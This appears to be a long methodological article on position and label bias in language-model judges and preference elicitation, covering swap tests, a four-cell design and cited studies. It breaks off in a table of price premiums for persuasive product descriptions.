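Shi and colleagues looked for this pattern in real judgments. They paired answers from about 40 models with a baseline answer, which came from the chatbot Vicuna-13B on one benchmark and from humans on the other. They measured the quality gap as the distance between each model's win rate and 50%. Judges were more consistent when this gap was large, but part of that relationship comes from how the win rate is calculated. A flipped pair counts as half a win for each side, so a model whose comparisons all flipped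 would have a win rate of 50% and a quality gap of zero, however good its answers were.

A better test sets in advance how close the two options are. *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) tested five models on 7,609 questions in Italian, each with two possible answers. In the easiest version, the models saw a passage containing the correct answer, and the other option was plausible but wrong. The second version left out the passage. In the third, both answers were irrelevant to the question, so the models had no basis for choosing.

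Position bias was almost absent in the easiest version and grew as the choice became less certain. Labruna and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but three versions without a numerical scale of uncertainty are not enough to establish that. The increase itself is credible, and it agrees with Wang and colleagues' results for GPT-4 and with the high flip rates on Mazur's near-identical stories.

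A hard question does not always involve a close choice between answers. JudgeBench questions are hard, yet Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped slightly less often on them than on MT-Bench questions. Once these judges had worked out which JudgeBench answer was correct, it was clearly better than the other. The easier MT-Bench questions include pairs of acceptable answers where the choice is partly a matter of taste.

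### Ties and the choice of measure

The advertising study shows how much ties can lower a judge's swap error. One question asked which version better preserved the original answer's usefulness. The answer was the same in both versions, so "tie" was a sensible reply, and the prompt told judges to choose it when in doubt. These are the results for unmarked advertisements.

| Judge | Share of ties | Swap error |
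|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 12.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 85% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 26.0% |

Apart from GPT-5.4, the judges that declared more ties had lower swap errors, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 12.3% is weak evidence of how it would behave if it had to name a winner on every pair.

Studies also count ties differently. Ai and colleagues treat a change from a tie to a winner as an error, whereas Chen and colleagues count only pairs where the judge picks the same position in both orders. The first method gives a higher figure for the same answers whenever a judge switches between a tie and a winner.

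A judge can have a low first-pick bias and still change its answers often when the order is swapped. For overall preference in the advertising study, GPT-5.4 chose the first version in 49% of its decisive answers, but its swap error was 13% for marked advertisements and 23% for unmarked ones. In the study by Norman and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini had a much smaller first-pick bias than GPT-5.4 but a higher flip rate on both benchmarks. Part of the higher flip rate is ordinary inconsistency, since GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the two least repeatable judges.

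### Which place judges favour

Ai and colleagues fitted an order term to each judge's answers about overall preference, and it corresponds to b in the formula.

| Judge | b, marked advertisements | b, unmarked advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.87 | −0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.80 | −0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.59 | −0.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.19 | −0.28 |
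| Kimi K3 | −0.19 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.24 | +0.47 |

Six of the eight judges favoured the second version, labelled "B". Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first, and GPT-5.4's b was too close to zero to tell which it favoured. With a b of −0.87, a judge that names a winner between two equally good versions will pick the second about 70% of the time. The human annotators, who saw the versions in random order, picked the first 51% of the time in both conditions.

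Opposite biases can cancel in a vote, but a panel in which six of eight judges favour the second position will tend to favour it too. A majority vote of these eight judges matched the human answers no better than the best single judge did. For marked advertisements, agreement was 47.9% for the vote and 48.1% for the best judge.

A model's bias can also change direction between tasks. Shi and colleagues found that a judge's preferred position often changed from task to task. When judges of research plans were right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original first, so they mostly leaned towards the first plan. Opus 4.6, which favoured the second version of the advertisements, had one of the most visible position biases in that study. GPT-5.4 was nearly neutral about advertisements but picked the first story 82% of the time in Mazur's benchmark, where it reasoned at high effort.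 An experimenter who corrects for a direction published elsewhere could therefore make the bias worse.

### What to expect from a judge

Some studies find little position bias. PARIKSHA, a multilingual study from 2024, reported over 90% consistency when the order of the answers changed. Its models are now old, but newer judges often reach that level on ordinary answers. In the study by Norman and colleagues, 10 of the 17 judges were consistent on more than 90% of MT-Bench pairs, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached that level on JudgeBench.

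A strong judge comparing answers of clearly different quality will probably flip on a few percent of pairs. Small, inexpensive models flip more often, and 10% to 20% is normal for them even on MT-Bench. When the answers differ by a sentence, or the question is about taste or hypothetical behaviour, a flip rate of 25% or more is a reasonable assumption for almost any model until a test on those pairs shows otherwise. Comparisons between successive versions of one system often fall into this group, because the versions tend to produce similar answers.

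A high consistency score in a paper is therefore useful only if its pairs were as close in quality as the ones the reader wants to judge. Someone choosing a judge can run the swap test on a few hundred of their own pairs, including the closest ones, and report the flip rate for the closest pairs separately, because averaging them with easy pairs would hide the cases where order decides the verdict.

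## Telling position from label

Opus 4.8 may have answered "B" 40 times in the opening section because it favours the second position, or because it favours the letter B wherever it appears. The ordinary swap cannot distinguish these explanations, because it changes an option's position and label together and so measures only the sum of the two effects, b.

*BayesJudge* (2026), a statistical method for evaluating judges, includes a proof that judging pairs in both orders identifies a judge's position bias, provided that a single number, b, describes all of the judge's bias. The proof does not specify what b consists of, so it does not separate position bias from label bias.

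In *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering over research papers, the system answered 50 multiple-choice questions and chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Since D was always the last option, the developers could not tell whether the system preferred the letter or the final position. They asked each question three times with the option texts in different slots and took a majority vote. Accuracy on their development questions rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, though only two answers changed. The vote works against either preference, so developers can use it to improve answers without knowing which one is responsible. They would need to know before changing the labels or comparing results from studies with different labels.

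### The four-cell design

The experimenter separates the effects of position and label by varying them independently. Option x appears first or second, and in each position it is labelled A or B, which gives four prompts per pair. In two of them, the option labelled B is listed above the option labelled A.

Suppose the utility gap d is 0.5 in favour of x. Listing x first adds 1.0 to the log-odds of choosing it, and listing it second subtracts 1.0. Labelling x "A" subtracts 0.6, and labelling it "B" adds 0.6. The log-odds of choosing x are the sum of d, the position term and the label term.

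| Place of x | Label of x | Log-odds of choosing x | Chance of choosing x |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0.5 + 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.9 | 71% |
| First | B | 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 2.1 | 89% |
| Second | A | 0.5 − 1.0 − 0.6 = −1.1 | 25% |
| Second | B | 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 0.1 | 52% |

The mean of the four log-odds is 0.5, which recovers d. The log-odds average 1.5 when x is first and −0.5 when it is second, and half the difference, 1.0, is the place effect. They average −0.1 when x is labelled A and 1.1 when it is labelled B, and half the difference, −0.6, is the label effect.

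The ordinary swap includes only the top and bottom rows. Their mean is also 0.5, so the swap gives the correct d. But half the difference between them is 0.4, so the experimenter would report a mild order effect and miss a place effect more than twice as large. At temperature 0, the model would choose x in both rows and look consistent. With the labels reversed, it would choose whichever option came first. If the label effect were −1.0 instead of −0.6, the ordinary swap would show no bias.

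The design also provides a check, because the two prompts in the usual layout give one estimate of d and the two with B above A give another. Here both are 0.5. If they differ in a real experiment, the unusual layout has changed how the model weighs the content. The check does not detect every disturbance. For example, if listing B above A made the place effect stronger or weaker, half of the change would end up in the estimate of the label effect.

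For a real experiment, fitting a logistic regression is better than calculating log-odds by hand, because a pair on which the model always picks x has infinite log-odds. The regression needs one d for each pair and shared terms for place and label. Four cells require twice as many requests as a swap, but an experimenter can run them on a sample of the pairs.

### What the ablations found

The best-known attempt to separate the effects of position and label predates this kind of design for pairwise choices. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023, presented at ICLR 2024), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues tested 20 models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. This is a different group from the Zheng and colleagues who built MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-4 leans towards "Assistant 1", and Zheng, Zhou and colleagues pointed out that this could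 come from the number 1 or from being listed first.

They measured bias as the spread in accuracy between questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D. A model with no bias should do about equally well on all four groups. They then shuffled the letters in one version, so that B could label an option in any position, and in another removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an option. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

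| Prompt | Spread, MMLU | Accuracy, MMLU | Spread, ARC | Accuracy, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual A/B/C/D | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Labels 1/2/3/4 | 3.8 | 65.8% | 2.1 | 82.3% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| No labels | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues shuffled the letters so that they were no longer tied to position, but the spread between letters barely changed. Removing the letters eliminated most of it. They concluded that the main cause was a prior preference for certain label tokens, such as "A". The spread that remained without labels was irregular, marginal for GPT-3.5 but still pronounced for Llama-30B and Falcon-40B. For two Llama 2 models, removing the labels slightly increased the spread on MMLU and ARC, as would happen if position and label effects had partly cancelled each other.

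The shuffling result is stronger evidence than the label-removal result, because removing the labels also changes how the model answers. GPT-3.5 had to write out the chosen option, and the open models were scored on how probable each option's text was. *Look at the Text* (2024) objected that work of this kind looked only at the first token, and compared that token with the answers models actually write. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, say research has found that generated text is less sensitive to position than token probabilities are. Some of the apparent label bias may therefore come from how the answer is read.

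Jeong and colleagues tested Claude 3 Haiku on MMLU, keeping or removing the answer labels and fixing or randomising the order of the options. They measured how far the model's selections were from an even spread over the positions (0 is perfectly even). The distance was 0.0191 with labels and a fixed order, 0.0101 without labels, 0.0033 with a random order and 0.0018 with both changes. Accuracy was 67.6% with neither change and at least 64.6% with either one alone, but it fell to 23.8% with both. They interpret this drop as the loss of the model's shortcuts. But chance on four options is 25%, and a scoring program that could no longer match answers to options would produce a similar figure, so the result with both changes is weak evidence about bias.

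Newer evidence from pairwise judging suggests that position plays a larger role. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to give the same answer in every order, then measured the remaining bias. They changed only the labels, only the order, or both, as in the usual swap. The table shows flip rates converted from their consistency scores for Llama 3.1 8B.

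| Benchmark | Labels only | Order only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.8% | 14.9% | 12.0% |
| JudgeBench | 21.0% | 54.5% | 41.7% |
| RewardBench | 12.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| PreferenceBench | 37.2% | 33.1% | 12.8% |

Order mattered more than labels on three of the four benchmarks. On PreferenceBench, changing only the order or only the labels flipped the model's choice on about a third of the pairs, while changing both flipped it on one in eight. Position and label effects that work in opposite directions would produce this pattern, as in the worked example. The training would also produce it, because it used only the usual swap and never showed the model a prompt with B above A. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues favour the second explanation. The model had already been debiased, so the figures do not establish which effect was larger before debiasing.

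### Which way the bias points

Researchers also disagree about which label or place models favour. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review the dispute in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values. One group they cite found a bias towards "A" in 43 models that persisted when the order was random, which points to the label. Another reported a bias towards the last option. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that Llama-30B most often chose A and GPT-3.5 most often chose C. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) put the correct answers to teaching questions in each of the four places and found that some models avoided D instead of favouring A, but its design could not show whether they were avoiding the letter or the last place.

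These results come from different models and tasks, so they need not contradict one another. Some of the disagreement also disappears in a forced choice between two options, because favouring A and avoiding B have the same effect on the answers.

Didenko and colleagues attribute the bias to labels and consider it specific to each model. There is good evidence that the bias varies by model. The claim that labels cause it rests mainly on the 2023 ablations, and it is too strong as a general rule because position still had an effect in those experiments and in the later judging study.

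Even large recent studies often don't separate the effect of position from that of the label. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer through the four positions for models up to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. They always kept the labels in alphabetical order, so what they call position bias combines the effects of position and label.

### Random letters, other labels and no labels

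One remedy is to give each pair random letters. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They gave each pair two different letters and presented it in both orders and four wordings. An item has different letters in different pairs, so a bias toward one letter cannot favour the same item throughout the experiment.

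The published algorithm draws the letters once per pair, before it goes through the wordings and orders, so any advantage one letter has over the other can persist through every repeat of a prompt instead of averaging out. The main finding of Chawla and colleagues is that the models' choices contain more cycles (preferring one item to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first) than any single ranking with random noise can explain. They checked that the cycles remained when wording and order were fixed, but they did not run the same check on letters, so letter effects that differ from pair to pair could account for some of the cycles. Drawing new letters for every request or swapping the two letters within each pair would reduce this risk.

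Assigning letters at random turns a shared bias into noise in each pair's result. If the experimenter records the letters, the regression can estimate their effects and remove some of that noise.

Replacing A and B with another fixed scheme is easier, but it offers less protection. In the tests on GPT-3.5, lower-case letters increased the spread on MMLU from 5.5 to 6.8 and letters in brackets to 8.1, while numbers reduced it to 3.8. Every fixed scheme also gives the first option the same label each time. A second scheme is useful as a check, because if the first-pick rate changes when only the labels change, the labels must be involved.

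Removing labels from the prompt eliminates the label effect entirely if the model can write out its choice. This is practical for short options such as "$3,000" and "a car", but not for two essays. Asking the model to answer "the first" or "the second" brings labels back, and the meaning of these labels ties them to position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that removing labels usually lowered accuracy and advised against it as a remedy.

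An experimenter can also measure the bias on options with no content, where d should be zero and any preference must come from the layout. *ABCD* (2026) uses questions and options made of random words, with a randomly chosen "correct" answer, to expose biases from labels, positions and the way the model has to answer. Jeong and colleagues repeatedly send a meaningless prompt and record which position the model picks. Combined with the four cells, such a test would give the position and label effects directly. These effects may not carry over to real options, because Yin and colleagues saw b change sign with the quality of the options.

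### The label check in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their estimated utilities depended on the option labels. They repeated the preference elicitation with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini using several pairs of labels, including A/B, Red/Blue, Alpha/Beta, 1/2, One/Two, X/Y and C/D. For every two label pairs, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the resulting utilities, which is 1 when one set is an exact increasing linear function of the other. The correlations were high, and much higher than with randomly generated utilities.

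This is good evidence that the ranking of outcomes, which the paper's claims are about, did not depend on the choice of "A" and "B" as labels. It is weak evidence that labels had no effect on individual answers, because Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders before fitting the utilities. A label tied to the first position helps each option equally often, so most of its effect cancels before the correlation is calculated.

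A correlation is also insensitive to the distortion that remains after averaging. Suppose that the order bonus b is 2, and the true gaps in a set of pairs are −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. After averaging the choice probabilities over both orders, gaps of 1, 2 and 3 look like gaps of 0.45, 1.05 and 1.83. The model's preferences appear much weaker than they are, but the correlation between the true and apparent gaps is still above 0.99. The utilities under A/B and 1/2 would have a similarly high correlation even if one scheme had a large bonus and the other had none. The correlation with random utilities does not reveal this distortion, since it only rules out the possibility that any two rankings would agree.

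The outcomes range from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Differences this large dominate a correlation, while label effects would show mainly in pairs whose outcomes are close in value. An experimenter could test for label bias by comparing first-pick rates and flip rates between labeling schemes for each pair.

### What happens inside the model

The cause of the bias is not settled. One proposal is that some letters are more common in a model's training data. But Zheng, Zhou and colleagues found that models of different sizes in the same family, trained on the same data, did not share a consistent bias. They suggested, but did not test, that the bias arises from an interaction between the training data, its order and the model's size.

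The prompt can also add bias. When Li, Li and colleagues put five solved examples before each question, the gap between the best and worst positions for the correct answer grew from 15.3 to 56.9 accuracy points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, but the effect on the largest models was small. With a prompt to think step by step, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, although the labels and positions were the same. A fixed pull towards one letter could still produce this difference if the model was less able to identify correct answers in Chinese, because the same b has more influence when d is small.

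The most direct evidence comes from changing a model's internal activity while it runs, which Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) did to 41 open judges in *Opening LLM Judges*. They ranked attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another, by their contribution to position bias, and switched off the top ones. The bias fell by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% when they switched off random heads. Switching off heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others. The bias therefore depends partly on a small set of components, but about half or more of it remained without them.

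They also found that 82% of the biased effect reached the verdict indirectly, through other components, which is hard to reconcile with a simple preference for a letter added at the last step. But when each position always has the same label, switching off a head cannot show which of the two it responds to.

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, tested whether a judge's internal activations can be used to predict, before the options are swapped, that its verdict will change. They had four small open judges compare 534 JudgeBench pairs in both orders. They recorded the activations just before each verdict in the original order and trained a linear classifier on them to predict flips. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen flipping pair above a randomly chosen stable one, so guessing scores 0.5. They compared this classifier with one that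 used only visible signs, such as the judge's stated confidence, its choice, the lengths of the answers and the difference between its scores for the two letters.

| Judge | Flip rate | AUROC from activations | AUROC from visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.640 | 0.578 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.762 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.850 | 0.776 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3% | 0.621 | 0.508 |

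The activations predicted flips better for every judge. The classifiers also worked without retraining on 1,802 MT-Bench comparisons, with AUROCs from 0.685 to 0.853. On 100 pairs, repeating the same order changed no verdicts and swapping the order changed between 19 and 47, so sampling did not cause the flips.

Shaik and colleagues say explicitly that this predictive result does not show that the judges use the decoded information. The linear classifier might be detecting that two answers are close in quality, which would make a flip likely whatever caused the bias. The method also needs access to a model's internals, which rules out most commercial judges.

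Their accuracy figures matter more to someone using a judge. In the original order, the judges agreed with JudgeBench's reference answer on 60% to 69% of the stable pairs, but on only 47% to 51% of the flipping pairs. The second result nearly follows from the definition of a flip. A judge that flips is right in exactly one of the two orders, so its accuracy over both orders is 50%, and its accuracy in one order will be near 50% if the better answers are spread evenly over the two positions. A judge may still know something about a pair it flips on, and Ebadian and colleagues' judges often explained the planted flaw correctly in the order they got right. But a single verdict on a flipping pair was about as accurate as a coin toss, and a user who asks in only one order cannot tell which pairs those are.

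## How much preference a single order can fake

Suppose a model has no preference between two options but picks whichever comes first 82% of the time, about the rate Mazur measured for GPT-5.4 on near-identical stories. If an experimenter asks 100 times in one order, the first option will win about 82 times. The odds are 4.6 to 1, or 1.5 on the log-odds scale. On the Elo scale, used in chess and on many model leaderboards, a win rate P corresponds to a gap of 400 × log10(P/(1 − P)) points, so the two options would appear to be 263 points apart even though the model values them equally.

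That is a large gap. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from 20 chatbots, and the most lopsided pairing among eleven of them had a win rate of 81%. Collecting more answers in the same order doesn't help. With 1,000 of them, the 95% interval around 82% runs from about 80% to 84%, which estimates d + b precisely but doesn't show how much of the sum is d.

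Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between a human's and a model's description of the same product, research paper or film, with every pair shown in both orders. In the 27 runs that recorded the position of the model's choice, the share of choices that went to the first description ranged from 10.9%, for GPT-3.5 choosing between GPT-4's film summaries and human ones, to 92.3%, for Llama 3.1 70B choosing between Mixtral's product descriptions and human ones. In the median run, the model's choice depended on order for 40% of the items.

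The first-pick rates put bounds on the results each order would have given alone. If GPT-3.5's valid answers were split evenly between the orders, it must have chosen GPT-4's summary at most 22% of the time when it came first and at least 78% of the time when it came second. By the same arithmetic, Llama chose Mixtral's text at least 85% of the time when it came first and at most 15% when it came second. An experimenter who used only one order would have reported a strong preference for or against machine-written text, depending on its position.

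### Rankings that come from the list

The same bias can produce a whole ranking. Suppose an experimenter's program pairs each of five listed items with every later one and always shows the earlier item first, as a simple loop does by default. A model that always picks the first option will then choose the top item in all four of its comparisons, the next item in three, and so on, and it will never choose the last.

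The result looks like that of a perfectly rational chooser. None of the ten groups of three that can be formed from the five items contains a cycle, and any utilities that decrease down the list reproduce all ten choices. The model has no preferences, but a utility model fits its answers exactly and would also predict its answers to any held-out pairs.

The bias can also be partial. If the model picks the first option with probability p, the item at place k in a list of n wins (n − k)p + (k − 1)(1 − p) comparisons on average. The table shows the five items' results for a model that always picks the first option and for one that does so 80% of the time. The last column gives the utilities that a Bradley–Terry model assigns to the items based on the second set of results.

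| Place in list | Wins, first-pick rate 100% | Expected wins, first-pick rate 80% | Fitted utility, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.6 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.57 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.21 |

The top and bottom items end up 2.42 apart on the log-odds scale, or about 420 Elo points.

If a model has a first-pick rate p of 80% and answers once per pair, the chance that a group of three options forms a cycle is p(1 − p), or 16%, compared with 25% for a model that answers by coin toss. If the experimenter asks each question 11 times and takes the majority answer, the 16% falls to about 1%. The ranking looks more coherent only because the extra answers measure the position bias more accurately.

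When the model picks the first option 80% of the time, the fitted utilities predict that an item beats the next one in the list about 65% of the time and that the top item beats the bottom one 92% of the time. The actual rate is 80% for every pair. Anyone with the answers for each pair can detect the bias by checking whether the win rate grows with distance in the ranking, as it should if the utilities are real. This check can't detect a model that always picks the first option, because widely spaced utilities would also give a 100% win rate for every pair.

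A more general test of coherence misses both cases. Chawla and colleagues test whether choices could come from any model that gives each item one fixed score and adds independent random noise. Such models all obey strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, x must beat z at a rate no lower than the larger of those two. All three rates in the faked ranking are 80%, so it obeys the rule.

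A fixed list order can also make a coherent model look incoherent. Suppose a model values three items at 0, 0.8 and 1.6, the list runs from worst to best, and being shown first adds 1 to an item's value. At temperature 0, the first item beats the second (1 against 0.8), the second beats the third (1.8 against 1.6), and the third beats the first (1.6 against 1), so the model's answers form a cycle.

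This weakens the evidence from Chawla and colleagues that cycles remain when wording and order are fixed. Fixing the order leaves the order bonus in every answer, so the three items above would also show a cycle in that test. Their data from both orders together are better evidence, because a constant advantage for the first place cannot change which of two items wins more often across both orders, and so cannot explain a full cycle.

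### When each pair gets its own random order

An experimenter might instead toss a coin for each pair, store the result, and use that order every time. If the model always picks the first option, the coin decides the winner of each pair. The three pairs in any group of three items have eight possible sets of winners, two of which are cycles, so on average a quarter of these groups will be cyclic. With five items, that is an average of 2.5 cycles, and about 12% of experiments will have none. With ten items, the chance of a ranking without cycles is about one in ten million.

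Repeating the questions in the stored orders gives the same answers every time, so the model would appear to hold firm but contradictory preferences, although it has none. Drawing a new order for every request avoids this, because the model's answers to each pair then split about evenly.

Xu and colleagues offer some evidence from real judges. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, at temperature 0, compare chatbots' answers to 805 instructions, using four sets of three chatbots. They showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged its probabilities. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% of instructions when the three chatbots clearly differed in quality and on 8.4% when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% in all four sets, close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. On more than 96% of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdict on at least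 one of the three pairs depended on the order.

With the orders assigned at random instead, GPT-4-Turbo produced more cycles. Using both orders reduced cycles by 17% to 44%, depending on the set. Some of that reduction may come from averaging over more answers rather than from removing the bias. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, using both orders slightly increased cycles. Averaging left many of its preferences close to 50%, where small differences decide the winner.

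Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause of cycles but not the only one. Some evidence supports calling it a major cause. Of the 180 cycles that GPT-4-Turbo produced with both orders, 178 included a pair on which its verdict changed with the order. But a verdict that changes with the order is also a sign that the two answers are close in quality, and close answers would produce cycles even without position bias. In these four sets, the claim that there are other causes rests on the remaining two cycles.

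Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but led to more cycles, so the number of cycles is a poor measure of position bias.

### What coherent answers can support

Many of the usual signs of a real preference can come from position alone if the experimenter uses a single order.

| What the experimenter observes | Can position alone produce it? |
|---|---|
| No cycles | Yes, if all pairs follow the order of one list |
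| A utility model fits the choices well | Yes, for the same reason |
| Repeated questions get the same answers | Yes |
| The ranking survives a change of wording | Yes, if the list order stays the same |
| Two models produce similar rankings | Yes, if both lean towards the same place |
| The choice changes when only the content of the options changes | No, apart from sampling noise |

The last row is the most useful. When one option stays in the same place and only the other changes, b contributes equally to both answers and cancels out of the difference. Even if Mazeika and colleagues had asked in only one order, GPT-4o's switch from the car to the money as the sum rose from $1,000 to $10,000 would have shown that it responds to the amount. But it would not have shown the sum at which GPT-4o values the car and the money equally, because b shifts that point.

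Readers can roughly check a published ranking for position bias by comparing it with the order in which the items entered the program. If the experimenter shuffled the list beforehand, the two should be unrelated, so a clear correlation suggests that position affected the ranking. List order cannot have produced the rankings of Mazeika and colleagues in this way, because they presented each pair in both orders.

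Stable results across conditions are no better evidence of a preference than a good fit is. In GYROval, Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action, and scored each model by how often it chose a designated side of a value scale. In the main run, the options always appeared in the same order. Automatic classification of the wording identified the designated answer in 141 items, and it was the second option in 129 of them. On those 141 items, a model that always picked the second option would score 91%, and one that always picked the first would score 9%. Even two models with no values that picked the first option 40% and 60% of the time would score 58% and 42%.

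Didenko and colleagues report that the models' rank order was much the same across topics, decision roles, languages and temperatures. But the order of the options did not change between these conditions, so a model's tendency to pick one position would also help keep the ranking stable. An earlier pilot that used both orders found no substantial effect, but its records don't include the number of items, the models or the effect sizes. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan a run with both orders.

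### Differences between models

Comparisons between models can have the same error, since each model has its own b. The best evidence comes from *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the 43-model study that Didenko and colleagues cite for a bias towards "A". Researchers had been comparing models' answers to opinion surveys with those of demographic groups, to find out whose views the models reflect. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied this method to 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the U.S. Census Bureau runs every year. They recorded the probability that each model, ranging from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, gave to each answer letter.

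They summarised each set of probabilities by its normalised entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its probability on one answer and 1 when it spreads the probability evenly. With the options in the survey's own order, the entropy of base models (those not trained to follow instructions) rose steadily with their size and barely depended on the question. For example, the models' answers had similar entropy on whether a person is male or female and on whether they gave birth in the past year, although people in the census divide almost evenly on the first question and mostly answer "no" to the second.

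A weaker bias towards "A" could explain why larger models' answers have higher entropy, and this is a simpler explanation than that they represent a more varied population. Under the choice formula, a model with no preference between two options has an entropy of 0.08 if its bias makes it answer "A" 99% of the time, and 0.84 if it answers "A" 73% of the time. The bias was indeed strongest in models of a few billion parameters or fewer.

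Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options. The entropy of the base models' answers rose to about 1 regardless of model size. Differences between models in how closely they matched demographic groups also disappeared, so most of those differences had come from order and labels. Just reversing the two answers to the question about sex changed whether GPT-2 seemed to represent a population with far too many women.

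They suggest that the same error could explain an earlier finding by Santurkar and colleagues that training on human feedback moves models towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. This is plausible, but they did not show that it accounts for the whole shift.

The survey is close to a worst case for position bias. A language model has no sex, income or health insurance, so d should be near zero on most of the questions. The models are also old, and the newest are GPT-4 and Llama 3. A model that always answers "A" must give perfectly even answers after averaging, so the even answers don't show that the models had no opinions. The differences between models also disappeared, which is the stronger result because it shows that a comparison in one order mostly measured b.

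### The price of the first place

How much preference a single order can fake depends on how large b is relative to the differences the experimenter cares about. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) made this comparison in money in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They asked models to recommend one of two products to a customer, replying only "Left" or "Right". In one test with products identical except for price, they raised the first-listed product's price until the model chose it only half the time, and took that premium as the value of being listed first.

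| Model | Premium that cancels the first place |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.0% |
| Nova Micro | more than 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | more than 80% |

For $130 headphones, being listed first offsets a price difference of about $1.30 for GPT-4o and $18 for GPT-4o mini. The last two models never reached the halfway point at any price tested. At equal prices, all seven models picked the first product almost every time, so their first-pick rates would have made them look equally biased.

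The premium depends on the model's sensitivity to price as well as on b. If each percentage point of extra price lowers the log-odds of a choice by λ, the first product falls to 50% at a premium of b/λ. A large premium can therefore come from a strong preference for the first position or a weak response to price. The second explanation fits the small models. When one of two identical products cost 10% more, and each came first equally often, GPT-4o picked the more expensive one in 1% of trials, GPT-4o mini in 35%, Nova Micro in 44% and Llama 3.1 8B in 50%.

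The ratio is what matters when judging a single-order experiment. A 5% price difference is larger than the premium for the first four models in the table, so they would usually choose the cheaper product in either order. GPT-4o mini would usually choose whichever product came first. These estimates come from only six pairs of headphones, and some are uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 8.8% to 21.0% for GPT-4o mini and from 1.2% to 11.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

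### Preferences that a single order hides

Order bias can also hide a real preference. When the favoured option comes second, a first-position bonus equal to the utility gap makes the model look indifferent, and a larger bonus makes it seem to prefer the other option.

A swap test on similar pairs shows how far off a single-order result could be. Suppose the test shows that b is at most 1.5 in either direction, which corresponds to a first-pick rate between 18% and 82% for equal options. If one option then wins 50% of the answers in a single order, its share on content alone could be anywhere from 18% to 82%. If it wins 90%, that share is between 66% and 98%. With this bound, a single-order result establishes which option the model prefers only if it is above 82% or below 18%.

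Buecheler and colleagues show how this affects conclusions about what persuades a model. They added one sentence to the description of one of two matched products and measured the premium at which the model stopped favouring that product. The table gives the premiums for GPT-4o for each position.

| Sentence added | Product shown first | Product shown second | Both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a printed serial number | 7.2% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
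| Only a few are left in stock | 6.1% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Over 1,000 customers chose it | 7.1% | 0% or less | 1.3% |
| Best-seller, over 10,000 customers chose it | 16.2% | 10.1% | 12.9% |
| Audio experts recommend it | 25.7% | 13.1% | 19.8% |

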